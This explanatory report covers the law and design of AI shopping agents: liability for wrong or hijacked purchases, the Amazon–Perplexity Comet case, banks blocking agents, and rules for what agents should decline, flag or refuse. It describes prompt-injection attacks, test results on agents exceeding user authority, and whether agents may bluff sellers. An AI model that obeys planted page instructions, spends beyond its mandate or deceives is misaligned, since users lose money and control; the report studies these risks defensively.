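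The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can presume some of these when the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove. Free software also counts as a product if a company supplies it commercially.

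But the directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, not for money lost on a bad purchase. It could help a user whose grocery agent ignored her peanut allergy and made her ill, but it doesn't help Ana with her warranty. Product liability law in the United States and the UK also generally excludes purely financial losses.

Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that users would bring many small claims against suppliers, given the cost of doing so and the arbitration clauses.

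### What banks and consumer groups want

Several American banks have started to specify in their terms who is responsible. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo has treated transactions that an AI agent submits through online banking as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). Citi's new terms make the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*).

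These terms may have less effect than they seem to. Customers can't waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so if a hacked agent's payment is unauthorised under the Act, a clause that defines it as authorised can't remove the cap on the customer's loss. The clause can still discourage people from complaining. It also may not apply to Ana's purchase, since Wells Fargo's section covers agents that use its online banking and she gave her card number to a shopping agent.

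Regulators are reportedly examining whether banks are unfairly shifting liability, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (7 December 2026). No regulator or court is known to have decided who bears the loss when an AI shopping agent buys the wrong thing. In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against banks for free and decides what is fair and reasonable, could provide an early answer.

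Banks have reason to complain, because they didn't choose the agent and can't see its instructions. But their proposals differ from the terms they write. In September, six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and Capital One, called for sellers and banks to know when an agent is involved, and for more transparency about how agents decide. Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports that they admitted customers don't know whether they will be protected or whom to ask for help. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private network rules that would also bind AI developers and shops, and thinks new legislation may be unnecessary.

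American consumer groups have long wanted Congress to extend the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments that fraudsters trick customers into making. That change would help users of hijacked agents if it also covered payments that fraudsters trick the agents into making. The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America attended the bankers' symposium, but the white paper doesn't represent their views.

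In July, the British government asked in *Modernising payment services regulation* whether its rules on consent, authentication and unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The FCA has told firms to consider the liabilities they take on by accepting an agent's payment instructions, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026).

Ashfords argues that neither the user nor the supplier should bear the loss for every unexpected purchase, and that liability should depend on the permissions, the safeguards and each party's conduct. That approach is fair, but it would make a $29 dispute expensive to decide. A simpler rule would put each loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it, which is also how UETA's drafters justified their rule on security procedures. The supplier would then pay when its agent breaks a clear limit, the seller would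 pay when its page deceives the agent, and Ana would pay when her instruction was vague. Losses from a hijack are the hardest to assign, because the supplier, the bank and the website that displayed the planted text could each have done something to stop it.

### What Ana gets back

Suppose Ana lives in Ohio, Germany or England and buys the headphones from a local shop with a credit card. She has only tried them on, and she complains within 14 days of delivery. The amounts she can claim from the shop and the supplier overlap, so she can't collect the same $29 from both.

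| What she wants back | Ohio | Germany | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| $189 for the headphones, if she returns them | Whatever the shop's returns policy allows | $189, perhaps less return postage | $189, perhaps less return postage |
| The extra $24, if she keeps them | Probably nothing | Probably nothing, unless the shop hid that it had personalised the price | Probably nothing |
| $29 for the warranty, if she keeps the headphones | Perhaps $29, if the box was deceptive or the agent had no authority to buy a warranty | $29, because the shop preselected it | $29, because the shop preselected it |
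| $12 a month for the trial | She can cancel, but needs a legal claim to recover past payments | Nothing to pay if she cancels in time or the order button failed to mention payment | Nothing to pay if she cancels in time or the order button failed to mention payment |
| A refund from her bank for the $18 overspend | Probably nothing | Perhaps, under the rule on unexpectedly high payments | Perhaps, under the rule on unexpectedly high payments |
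| Charges by a thief who got her card number from the agent | All but $50 at most, and usually everything under network rules | All but €50 at most, unless she was grossly negligent | All but £35 at most, unless she was grossly negligent |
| Compensation from the agent supplier | Probably little, because of its disclaimers | Perhaps any remaining loss, if the agent broke her clear limit | Perhaps any remaining loss, more easily if she paid for the agent |

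## May shops and banks turn away a customer's agent?

Shops and banks may usually turn away a customer's agent. Shops in the United States, the EU and the UK have no general duty to sell to a customer's software, and they can block programs they don't want. It is less clear whether a shop can also sue the agent's supplier. A US appeals court made such lawsuits harder in August 2026, when it ruled that the user, not the supplier, visits the shop. British and European banks have less freedom than shops, because their customers have a legal right to use certain licensed companies.

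### What Comet did on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer. If Ana asks its assistant to find headphones on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. If she is logged in, the assistant can also use her account and the checkout.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon accused Perplexity's Comet of breaking both rules. Its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, alleges that Perplexity passed off the agent's activity as coming from Google Chrome. Even if Comet had identified itself, the terms would have barred it from the checkout, which is not public.

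On 31 October 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), telling it to stop using its agents on Amazon. Perplexity had agreed to keep them off the site about a year earlier but started using them there again with Comet, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Amazon sued a few days after sending the letter.

### Whose permission counts?

Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian statute, which both prohibit access to a computer without authorisation. Perplexity replied that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*.

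Ana can give permission to use what is hers, such as her password and her money, but the servers belong to Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a website can withdraw an outside company's access even if users willingly gave that company their passwords. The judges compared the website to a bank, which can throw out a visitor who arrives with a shotgun even if a customer lent him the key to a safe deposit box.

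Judge Maxine Chesney followed that case on 9 March 2026. She found "strong evidence" for Amazon's claim and reasoned that a user's permission doesn't necessarily amount to Amazon's, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Her preliminary injunction barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems while the lawsuit continued. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

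### The appeal

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as one in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he added, according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August the panel, which included Tung, rejected that picture and threw out the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains the reasoning. Ana's browser fetches the page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive pictures of that page and send instructions back to the browser, but they never contact Amazon's servers. The assistant can't be the intruder either, because the statute applies to people and companies, and the court considered the assistant a tool. Ana is therefore the one who accesses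 Amazon. The California claim failed for the same reason.

The judges were also reluctant to stretch a criminal statute. If Perplexity was breaking in, its users might be guilty of helping.

Contract law also treats the agent as Ana's tool, as UETA's comment does. This helps suppliers, because a shop can hold Ana to the purchase and also treat the agent's visit as hers if it wants to sue. In comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against the users themselves. Such claims seem unlikely to succeed against an ordinary customer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the CFAA as covering people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and Ana may enter her own account. But the Court left open whether a website's terms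 can put an area off limits.

The August ruling may not protect other agents. Meta's Muse works on a virtual machine that Meta provides, so Meta's computers probably do contact the shop directly. That would make its situation much closer to the one in *Power Ventures*. Wilson Sonsini advises suppliers to avoid such connections. Courts elsewhere may also disagree with the Ninth Circuit. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had broken the CFAA by getting another company to access Ryanair's website. The judge overturned the verdict the next year, but only because Ryanair hadn't proved the $5,000 loss that the statute requires.

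#### The position in December 2026

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case is back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the panel drew its technical account largely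 from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (EFF, 2026), which digital rights groups and Mozilla filed in support of Perplexity, and found it consistent with both companies' descriptions. No ruling on the new complaint is known, and no injunction is in force.

### What a shop's terms can add

The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind Amazon's customers, so the simplest contract claim is against Ana. Suing her would be pointless, because Amazon would have to show what it lost by selling her headphones, and closing her account would hurt her far more.

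A shop can sue the agent's supplier for breach of contract only if the supplier also accepted the shop's terms. Otherwise, the shop could argue that the supplier knowingly led customers to break their contracts or interfered with the shop's servers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists both theories among those the court left open. A small shop whose ban on agents appears only in terms linked at the bottom of the page would find the ban harder to enforce, because American courts rarely uphold terms presented that way.

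European law also lets shops restrict automated visitors by contract in some cases. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a Dutch fare-comparison site took data from Ryanair's website, although Ryanair's terms prohibited this. The EU Court of Justice held that the Database Directive doesn't prevent such a contractual ban when the directive doesn't protect the data. Unlike the comparison site, Ana is a consumer, so she could argue that a ban on using an agent is an unfair term. A court would have to decide whether the ban significantly disadvantages her, which isn't obvious if she can still order by hand.

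A shop can also block an agent without suing. Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a pop-up about a breach of conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Website owners traditionally use a file called robots.txt to list which automated visitors should stay away, but Amazon could not list Muse because it did not identify itself by name (Manic, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, 2026). Amazon reportedly plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026).

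### Good and bad reasons to refuse

Amazon said it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, for reasons of security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon alleges that Muse appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse uses stored passwords without seeing them.

Agents can pose a real security risk. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a weakness in Comet that let attackers use planted instructions to read data in the user's other open tabs, according to Search Engine Journal. A shop that stores millions of cards is right to keep such an agent out until the agent's supplier fixes the problem. But a flaw in one agent is little reason to exclude another that has passed a security test.

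Fraud is a reason to make agents identify themselves. Thieves use software to test stolen cards, and a shop can't easily tell that software from Ana's agent if both look like Chrome. Shops also have a reason to hesitate if it's unclear who pays for mistakes, though clearer rules or a contract with the supplier could deal with that.

Perplexity thinks Amazon's real motive is advertising. Amazon earned about $56 billion from adverts in 2024, and an agent that goes straight to the product doesn't look at them the way a person does. The loss may be smaller than Amazon fears, because sponsored slots also strongly influenced agents in the CAVEAT tests. Protecting this income is a legitimate business aim, but it is a weak reason to turn away customers' agents, because part of what the shop would lose is its ability to steer customers.

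For Ana, exclusion mainly means that her agent can compare fewer shops. Suppose Amazon sells the headphones for $165 and the only shop open to her agent charges $189. She pays $24 more and may never learn why. She could check Amazon herself, but a blind customer, or someone who struggles with English, might not be able to shop without an agent. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

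Amazon's spokesperson said shopping agents should respect a shop's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. But in January 2026 small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products for Buy for Me without asking them first. Amazon let them opt out, which is roughly what it wanted Meta to let it do.

A small shop that turns away an agent does little harm, because the agent can shop elsewhere. A ban on all outside agents by the country's largest shopping site is harder to justify, especially if the site offers its own agent.

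### Banks

Banks have a stronger case than shops for turning agents away, because a hijacked agent could empty an account. *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in October 2026 American banks were restricting outside agents because they feared unauthorised transactions and unclear liability. They had already found agents they had never vetted inside customers' accounts (Hale, *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*, 2026). In November, Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide and NatWest moved to keep agents out of customer accounts in the UK.

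Some of these banks are also potential competitors. A year earlier, Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest and Lloyds were preparing trials of AI agents for their own retail customers. This is a reason for someone else to check the banks' security concerns, which may still be valid.

UK law already provides a way to do this. All five were among the nine banks that the CMA ordered in 2017 to build what became open banking. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a customer has the right to let an authorised company read her payment account or start payments from it. The company must identify itself to the bank but doesn't need a contract with it. The bank can refuse access only if it has evidence of a risk of unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the regulator. EU law has the same structure.

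A British bank can therefore probably block an agent that logs in through its website with Ana's password if the agent's supplier isn't authorised. It can't turn away an authorised company just because the company uses a language model. The right covers only payment accounts, not her mortgage or most investments.

American customers have less to rely on. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule on sharing account data in 2024, but in October 2025 a federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing it while the bureau reconsidered it. Even if enforced, the rule would give customers no general right to have software make payments.

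### A right to send an agent

The UK could extend the open banking model to shops. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set up "smart data" schemes in other sectors, which require businesses to share a customer's data with authorised companies the customer chooses. A scheme can also let these companies act for the customer, a power a shopping agent would need. The government's earlier plans included retail, but no scheme yet requires shops to admit these companies.

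The EU's Digital Markets Act requires very large platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give a user, or a company she authorises, continuous access to the data she generates there. Ana's agent could use this access to learn what she has bought before, but the Act wouldn't entitle it to place an order.

In the United States, Senator Warner and others proposed a right to delegate in the ACCESS Act of 2019. The bill would have required large social media and messaging companies to let users appoint a registered outside agent to manage their accounts, but Congress never passed it. A similar duty for large shopping sites would fit well with the public list of suppliers in Warner's later draft bill on AI agents, because shops could use the list to check who runs an agent before letting it in.

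The main objection to a duty to admit agents is that shops should be free to decide how they sell. The duty would also cost money to meet and could expose a shop to attacks through a supplier it didn't choose. These are good reasons to limit the duty to very large sites and to let them suspend an agent when they have evidence against it, as banks can.

Disability law may require shops to accept some customers' agents before other laws do. The Equality Act 2010 requires British service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. If a blind customer needs an agent to operate a badly designed page, a shop that blocks all agents could be breaking that duty. No known court ruling addresses this question.

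### Offers for people only

A shop could also let agents in but withhold some offers from them, because a discount meant to tempt a person into browsing is wasted on software that buys one item and leaves. Sellers are generally allowed to do this. In English law, a price on a shop's page is usually only an invitation to make an offer, so the shop can decline the agent's order. But a shop that advertised the headphones at $165 and hid the fact that agents couldn't get that price might be misleading its customers.

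Offers open only to people sometimes protect other buyers. Resellers use software to buy up concert tickets within seconds, and since 2016 American law has prohibited them from getting around the limits that ticket sellers set. For headphones, a limit of one pair per customer would prevent most bulk buying, and Ana's agent could comply with it. A right to send an agent would need to cover offers as well as access, because otherwise a shop could admit the agent and show it only the $189 pair.

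## What should a shopping agent refuse, and what should it flag?

A shopping agent should buy what its user asked for and decline optional extras. It should flag anything that changes the cost, the length of a commitment or the user's legal rights, by stopping to tell her before it continues. It should refuse purchases that she has no right to authorise or that would defraud someone. Developers' rules and regulators' statements support much of this, but some of it is supported only by argument.

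### What developers tell their agents to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats spending money as a side effect that a model must control. Before a long task, the model and the user should agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the model may try to achieve, how much time, money and access it may use, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the model replies with a single summary that includes the flights, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It asks for corrections before booking.

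The agent must not go beyond the agreed scope, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. If Ana's agent found a much better pair of headphones for $210, it should tell her and wait for her decision. The scope also expires after a set time, and any other agent that helps with the task must keep to the same limits.

OpenAI wants models to prefer steps that are easy to undo. A model that tidies an inbox should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. A shopping agent could apply the same idea by choosing a shop with free returns over one that is $3 cheaper but doesn't accept returns. OpenAI also wants models to assume that users have ordinary preferences, so that they don't ask trivial questions. It combines these aims in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling what they do in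 the real world.

An agent should be particularly careful with instructions on a web page. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security steps on a company wiki, but an attacker has added a step that turns off two-factor authentication. The model should point this out and ask before changing anything. A shopping agent should be just as suspicious of a sentence on a shop's page claiming that Ana has already agreed to a warranty.

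Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly says that Claude should treat instructions in emails, documents and search results as information, not as commands. It says that pausing for human confirmation is most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. Because waiting can take a lot of time, it suggests that Claude keep working on other parts of the task or make choices that people can reverse.

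### How well do models follow these rules?

OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to ask the user before completing a purchase or sending an email. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in every test that involved a financial transaction. OpenAI thinks 91% is an underestimate because the test had flaws.

The agent was less reliable at refusing. It refused 97% of prohibited financial tasks, such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes ones, such as transfers between accounts. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks when it ran on the o3 model.

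The agent was less reliable at resisting planted instructions. When it used its visual browser, it ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of a set of difficult cases. It resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it look up private data and send it to someone else. These figures are for the model alone, without the filters OpenAI placed around it.

Newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what the user authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a separate computer-use safety test, unintended behaviour fell from 22% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra, according to Tenten. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is also significantly more robust to prompt injection.

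OpenAI based its test of exceeding authority on a security incident, so Astra's perfect score is only indirect evidence that it wouldn't buy a $29 warranty without permission. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### What regulators expect

British regulators want users to decide how much an agent may do. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's guidance for consumers describes two options, approving each transaction or letting the agent act within limits the user has set. The CMA expects suppliers to make these controls easy to use and to explain what each choice does. The CMA and the data protection regulator also advise users to check whether a permission covers one task or continues afterwards.

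The FCA considered the longer term in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance that Sheldon Mills chaired. The review aims to let consumers grant agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority", according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes people gradually moving from doing tasks themselves to setting boundaries and overseeing results.

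Insurance News reports that users might approve changes at key points or review a log of what the agent did. A log works well for headphones that Ana can return, but it doesn't help with a payment she can't recover, because she sees it only after the agent has paid.

In November the FCA gave financial firms examples of good and poor practice. It said AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). The examples, collected in *AI in financial services* (2026), draw on the regulator's supervision, its contact with the industry and its programmes for testing AI.

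According to Albu, the FCA expects firms that deal with a customer's agent to consider how they will recognise the agent, find out what the customer has allowed it to do, and help her if something goes wrong. These would be sensible questions for a headphone shop too, even though it isn't a financial firm.

### A graded rule

All this shows that agents need limits and that users should control them, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do about a preselected warranty when its user asked only for "headphones". A rule with four grades can settle such cases.

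#### Buy what fits the mandate

An agent should complete an ordinary purchase on its own if the user has allowed this and the order fits her instructions. The FCA's second option permits this, and OpenAI considers it impractical to confirm every step. Ana's agent, for example, doesn't need to ask her which of two suitable pairs of headphones to buy, because she gave it the job of choosing.

If a limit is unclear, the agent should use the stricter reading. If it applies "at most $200" to the whole bill, it may ask Ana an unnecessary question, but if it applies the limit only to the headphones, it may spend $18 more than she intended.

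#### Decline extras

The main reason for an agent to decline extras is that a wrong refusal is usually easier to fix than a wrong purchase. Ana can often buy a warranty later, but getting out of one may take emails, phone calls and a dispute with the seller. EU and UK law support this approach, because they don't treat a box that the seller ticked as the buyer's consent. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a rule that the cart may contain only what the user asked for sharply reduced unwanted extras.

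The agent should mention the declined warranty in its receipt, so that Ana can still buy it. An item isn't an extra if the purchase is useless without it. If she asks for a wired microphone and it comes without a cable, a $6 cable within her budget is part of the request.

#### Flag changes to cost, duration or legal rights

The agent should stop if the total exceeds the spending limit, if the purchase involves recurring payments, or if the user would give up an important right. Few people who ask for headphones expect to agree to a monthly charge or lose the right to go to court. If the agent doesn't tell Ana about such terms, she may learn of them only when she has a problem.

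Published rules support most of this. OpenAI requires models to stop at a cost limit, and the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require agents to give users key facts before asking them to confirm a contract. The case for extending that duty to ordinary legal terms, such as an arbitration clause or a ban on returns, rests on argument rather than a published rule.

#### Refuse what the user can't authorise

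Asking Ana solves a problem only if she is entitled to decide. She can't approve a personal purchase on her employer's card, or take out a phone contract in her brother's name without his permission. She also can't approve a false claim that she is a student, because the shop would bear the loss. Agency law has long excused human agents from obeying illegal instructions, and the same limit makes sense for software.

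An agent often can't verify whose card it is using or how old someone is. It should refuse when it has clear evidence of a problem. Otherwise, it should act like a shop assistant, who doesn't ask every customer where she works.

An agent should refuse only a narrow set of purchases. OpenAI trained its 2025 agent not to gamble or buy regulated goods, though many adults can legally do both. A supplier can decline to offer a service without claiming that the user has no right to it. If Ana chooses an expensive loan or an ugly sofa, the agent should warn her and leave the decision to her.

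### Ana's order under the rule

The table applies the rule to Ana's order and to some terms that other orders might include.

| Part of the order | What the agent should do | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Headphones at $189 | Buy them | OpenAI's rule on scope and the FCA's guidance |
| Preselected $29 warranty | Remove it and mention it in the receipt | Argument, with support from EU and UK law |
| A warranty that the seller won't remove | Try another shop or ask Ana, because the total is $218 | OpenAI's rule on cost limits |
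| Free trial that renews at $12 a month | Decline it | Argument |
| Automatic renewal of a service she did request | Flag the later price, the renewal date and how to cancel | Argument, based on what subscription laws make sellers disclose |
| Arbitration clause | Follow her standing choice, or ask if she hasn't made one | Argument |
| Data sharing | Provide what the order needs, decline the rest, and flag requests for sensitive data | OpenAI's rule on sensitive data, extended by argument |
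| Paying by credit or instalments | Always flag it | Argument, with support from the FCA's concern about agents that arrange borrowing |
| A payment she can't reverse | Flag it and look for a safer method | OpenAI's rule on irreversible steps |

Arbitration clauses are the hardest to handle because they are so common in American standard terms. If the agent asked Ana about each one, she would soon stop reading the requests. It should ask her once whether she minds such clauses for small purchases, remember the answer, and ask again for a large purchase, such as a $20,000 kitchen. Some clauses let the customer opt out by writing to the company within a set period, often 30 days, and the agent could prepare that letter for her. In Germany or England, the clause in Ana's order wouldn't bind her, so the agent wouldn't need to ask about it.

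The agent should flag credit even if the price fits. Splitting $189 into four payments keeps Ana under her limit, but it also creates a debt and perhaps late fees. The agent should also check the seller when a payment can't be reversed. An unfamiliar shop that accepts only bank transfers or cryptocurrency may well be a fraud, so the agent should leave unless Ana has a good explanation.

### How often should the agent ask?

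Each of these flags takes some of Ana's attention. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything. If the agent asks too rarely, Ana is left with charges and terms she didn't expect.

#### How people respond to approval requests

Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of software. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. In the study's online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

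People can start to tune out warnings almost immediately. Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings and found a large drop in visual processing the second time a warning appeared. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better.

The design of a warning also matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. The browsers had different users and warnings, so design may not explain the whole gap, but people don't ignore every warning.

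The best figures on how people supervise AI agents come from programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so this doesn't prove that users approved them without reading. In another Anthropic study, new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching the work and stepping in. Ana can't easily do that, because a purchase is over in seconds.

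None of these studies shows how often a shopper would notice a $29 warranty on an agent's approval screen. An agent supplier could find out by testing versions of the screen with volunteers.

#### A simple expected-loss rule

An agent should ask before taking a step if

p × r × L > c

where

- p is the chance that the user doesn't want the step
- r is the chance that she notices the problem when the agent asks
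- L is what she would lose if the step went ahead, after any refund
- c is the cost of interrupting her.

Suppose an interruption takes Ana a minute and a half and she values her time at $20 an hour, so c is $0.50. There is an 80% chance that she doesn't want the $29 warranty, and a 50% chance that she would miss it on the approval screen. Asking her prevents an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.5 × $29, or $11.60. That is much more than $0.50, so the interruption is justified.

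But the agent can also decline without asking. Suppose that if Ana did want the warranty, she would pay $2 to avoid the trouble of buying it later.

| What the agent does about the warranty | Calculation | Expected cost to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it without asking | 0.8 × $29 | $23.20 |
| Asks her | $0.50 + 0.8 × 0.5 × $29 | $12.10 |
| Removes it and mentions it later | 0.2 × $2 | $0.40 |

Asking performs badly here because Ana overlooks the warranty half the time. If she always noticed it, asking would cost $0.50, almost the same as declining. The case for declining extras by default therefore depends a lot on how often people overlook them. It would also be weaker for an extra she couldn't buy later, such as travel insurance that the seller offers only at booking.

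By the same rule, the agent shouldn't ask about arbitration every time. If one headphone order in 500 leads to a dispute in which the arbitration clause costs Ana $200, her expected loss is $0.40 per order, which is less than the cost of asking even if she reads every word. For the $20,000 kitchen, a one-in-50 chance of losing $5,000 would make the expected loss $100, so the question is worth asking.

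Refund rights reduce L, so an agent should ask more questions before buying from an Ohio shop that refuses returns than from a German shop, where a mistake may cost Ana only the postage.

So far, the calculation treats each request separately. Suppose Ana gets one important request a week, about a step with an expected loss of $20, and notices the problem 80% of the time. The request saves her $16 on average. If the agent adds 19 trivial requests and she then notices the problem only 20% of the time, the important request saves her only $4. The trivial requests have cost her $9.50 in time and $12 in lost protection, or about $1.13 each, which is more than twice the $0.50 cost of the interruption alone.

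All these numbers are invented for illustration, but a supplier could estimate most of them. If 80% of users remove a warranty when they are shown it clearly, the agent has a reasonable value for p. Losing privacy or the right to go to court is harder to price, so the agent needs Ana's own preferences as well as an average.

When the agent asks Ana to approve an order, it should begin with whatever differs from her instruction. For example, it could tell her that the total is $218, which is $18 over her limit, and that the shop added a $29 warranty. The most prominent button should remove the warranty. If Ana doesn't answer, the agent should let the order lapse, because silence is poor evidence that she agrees.

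### May the agent bluff or lie?

An agent that bargains has to decide what to tell the seller as well as what to tell Ana. It may keep her $200 limit secret, because buyers generally have no duty to reveal how much they would pay. The agent can decline to answer if the seller asks, or open with an offer of $150.

A false statement is riskier. If a false statement of fact persuades the other side to make a contract, American and English law can let them undo it. This can apply even if the speaker believed the statement, though American law then requires it to be material. If a court treats the agent as Ana's tool, the seller could hold the agent's false statement against her even though she never asked it to lie.

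Suppose the agent falsely claims that another shop has offered the headphones for $140. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a landlord allegedly got a tenant to accept a higher rent by inventing an offer from someone else. The highest court in Massachusetts let the tenant's claim proceed. A seller could make a similar argument against a buyer's agent that invents a competing price.

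"My limit is $170" is a harder case because it is false, but experienced negotiators rarely take such statements literally. Since *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), English judges have treated a person's intentions as facts that he can misrepresent. But a seller would have to show that it relied on the statement, and a court might doubt that a shop that haggles regularly believed a buyer's first "limit".

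#### The rules for lawyers

Lawyers are a useful comparison because they must be loyal to a client while dealing with the other side. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids them to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. Its official comment allows some bluffing, because estimates of price and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact.

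Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 06-439 (2006), a buyer may overstate its confidence that it could find another supplier, but an employer's lawyer may not claim that a benefit would cost $100 per employee when the lawyer knows it would cost $20. The English solicitors' code is stricter as written, because it forbids them to mislead clients, the court "or others" and has no express exception for bargaining.

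#### Should software follow the looser rule?

The best argument for letting an agent bluff is that everyone else does it. American law professor James White argued in *Machiavelli and the Bar* (1980) that misleading an opponent about one's true settling point is the essence of negotiation. If Ana's agent is the only honest party, she may pay more.

One model can negotiate for millions of people, so if it bluffs, sellers will learn to ignore its claims, even true ones such as "we have a lower offer". Agents known to be truthful could settle more quickly. A more speculative risk is that a model trained to deceive sellers would become more willing to deceive its own user.

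OpenAI treats deception as a high-risk activity that a model must avoid unless its instructions explicitly authorise it. This seems to let a user permit a bluff, though OpenAI's rules against illegal conduct should still rule out fraud. Under Anthropic's stricter constitution, Claude should basically never lie to anyone, and in a negotiation it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

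Anthropic has been consulting law firms and studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other over prices, customer-service disputes or even pay, according to a Financial Times story relayed by 凤凰网. It wants agents to be sceptical without becoming paranoid.

Lawyers have to be honest with an opponent, but they don't generally have to make sure the opponent gets a good deal. The same rule would suit a shopping agent, which should be honest with the seller but shouldn't make concessions at Ana's expense unless she agrees.

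The best rule for agents is somewhat stricter than American lawyers' practice. Agents may stay silent, refuse to answer questions and make low offers, but they shouldn't invent facts or negotiating limits. The law often tolerates invented limits, so that part of the rule is an argument about what agents should do.

A supplier can also make this honesty less of a disadvantage by authorising the agent to spend only $170 at first and requiring Ana's approval for anything more. The agent could then truthfully tell the seller that it can't go above $170 without asking. If the system releases another $30 automatically, without Ana's approval, that statement is a bluff.

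### Limits outside the model

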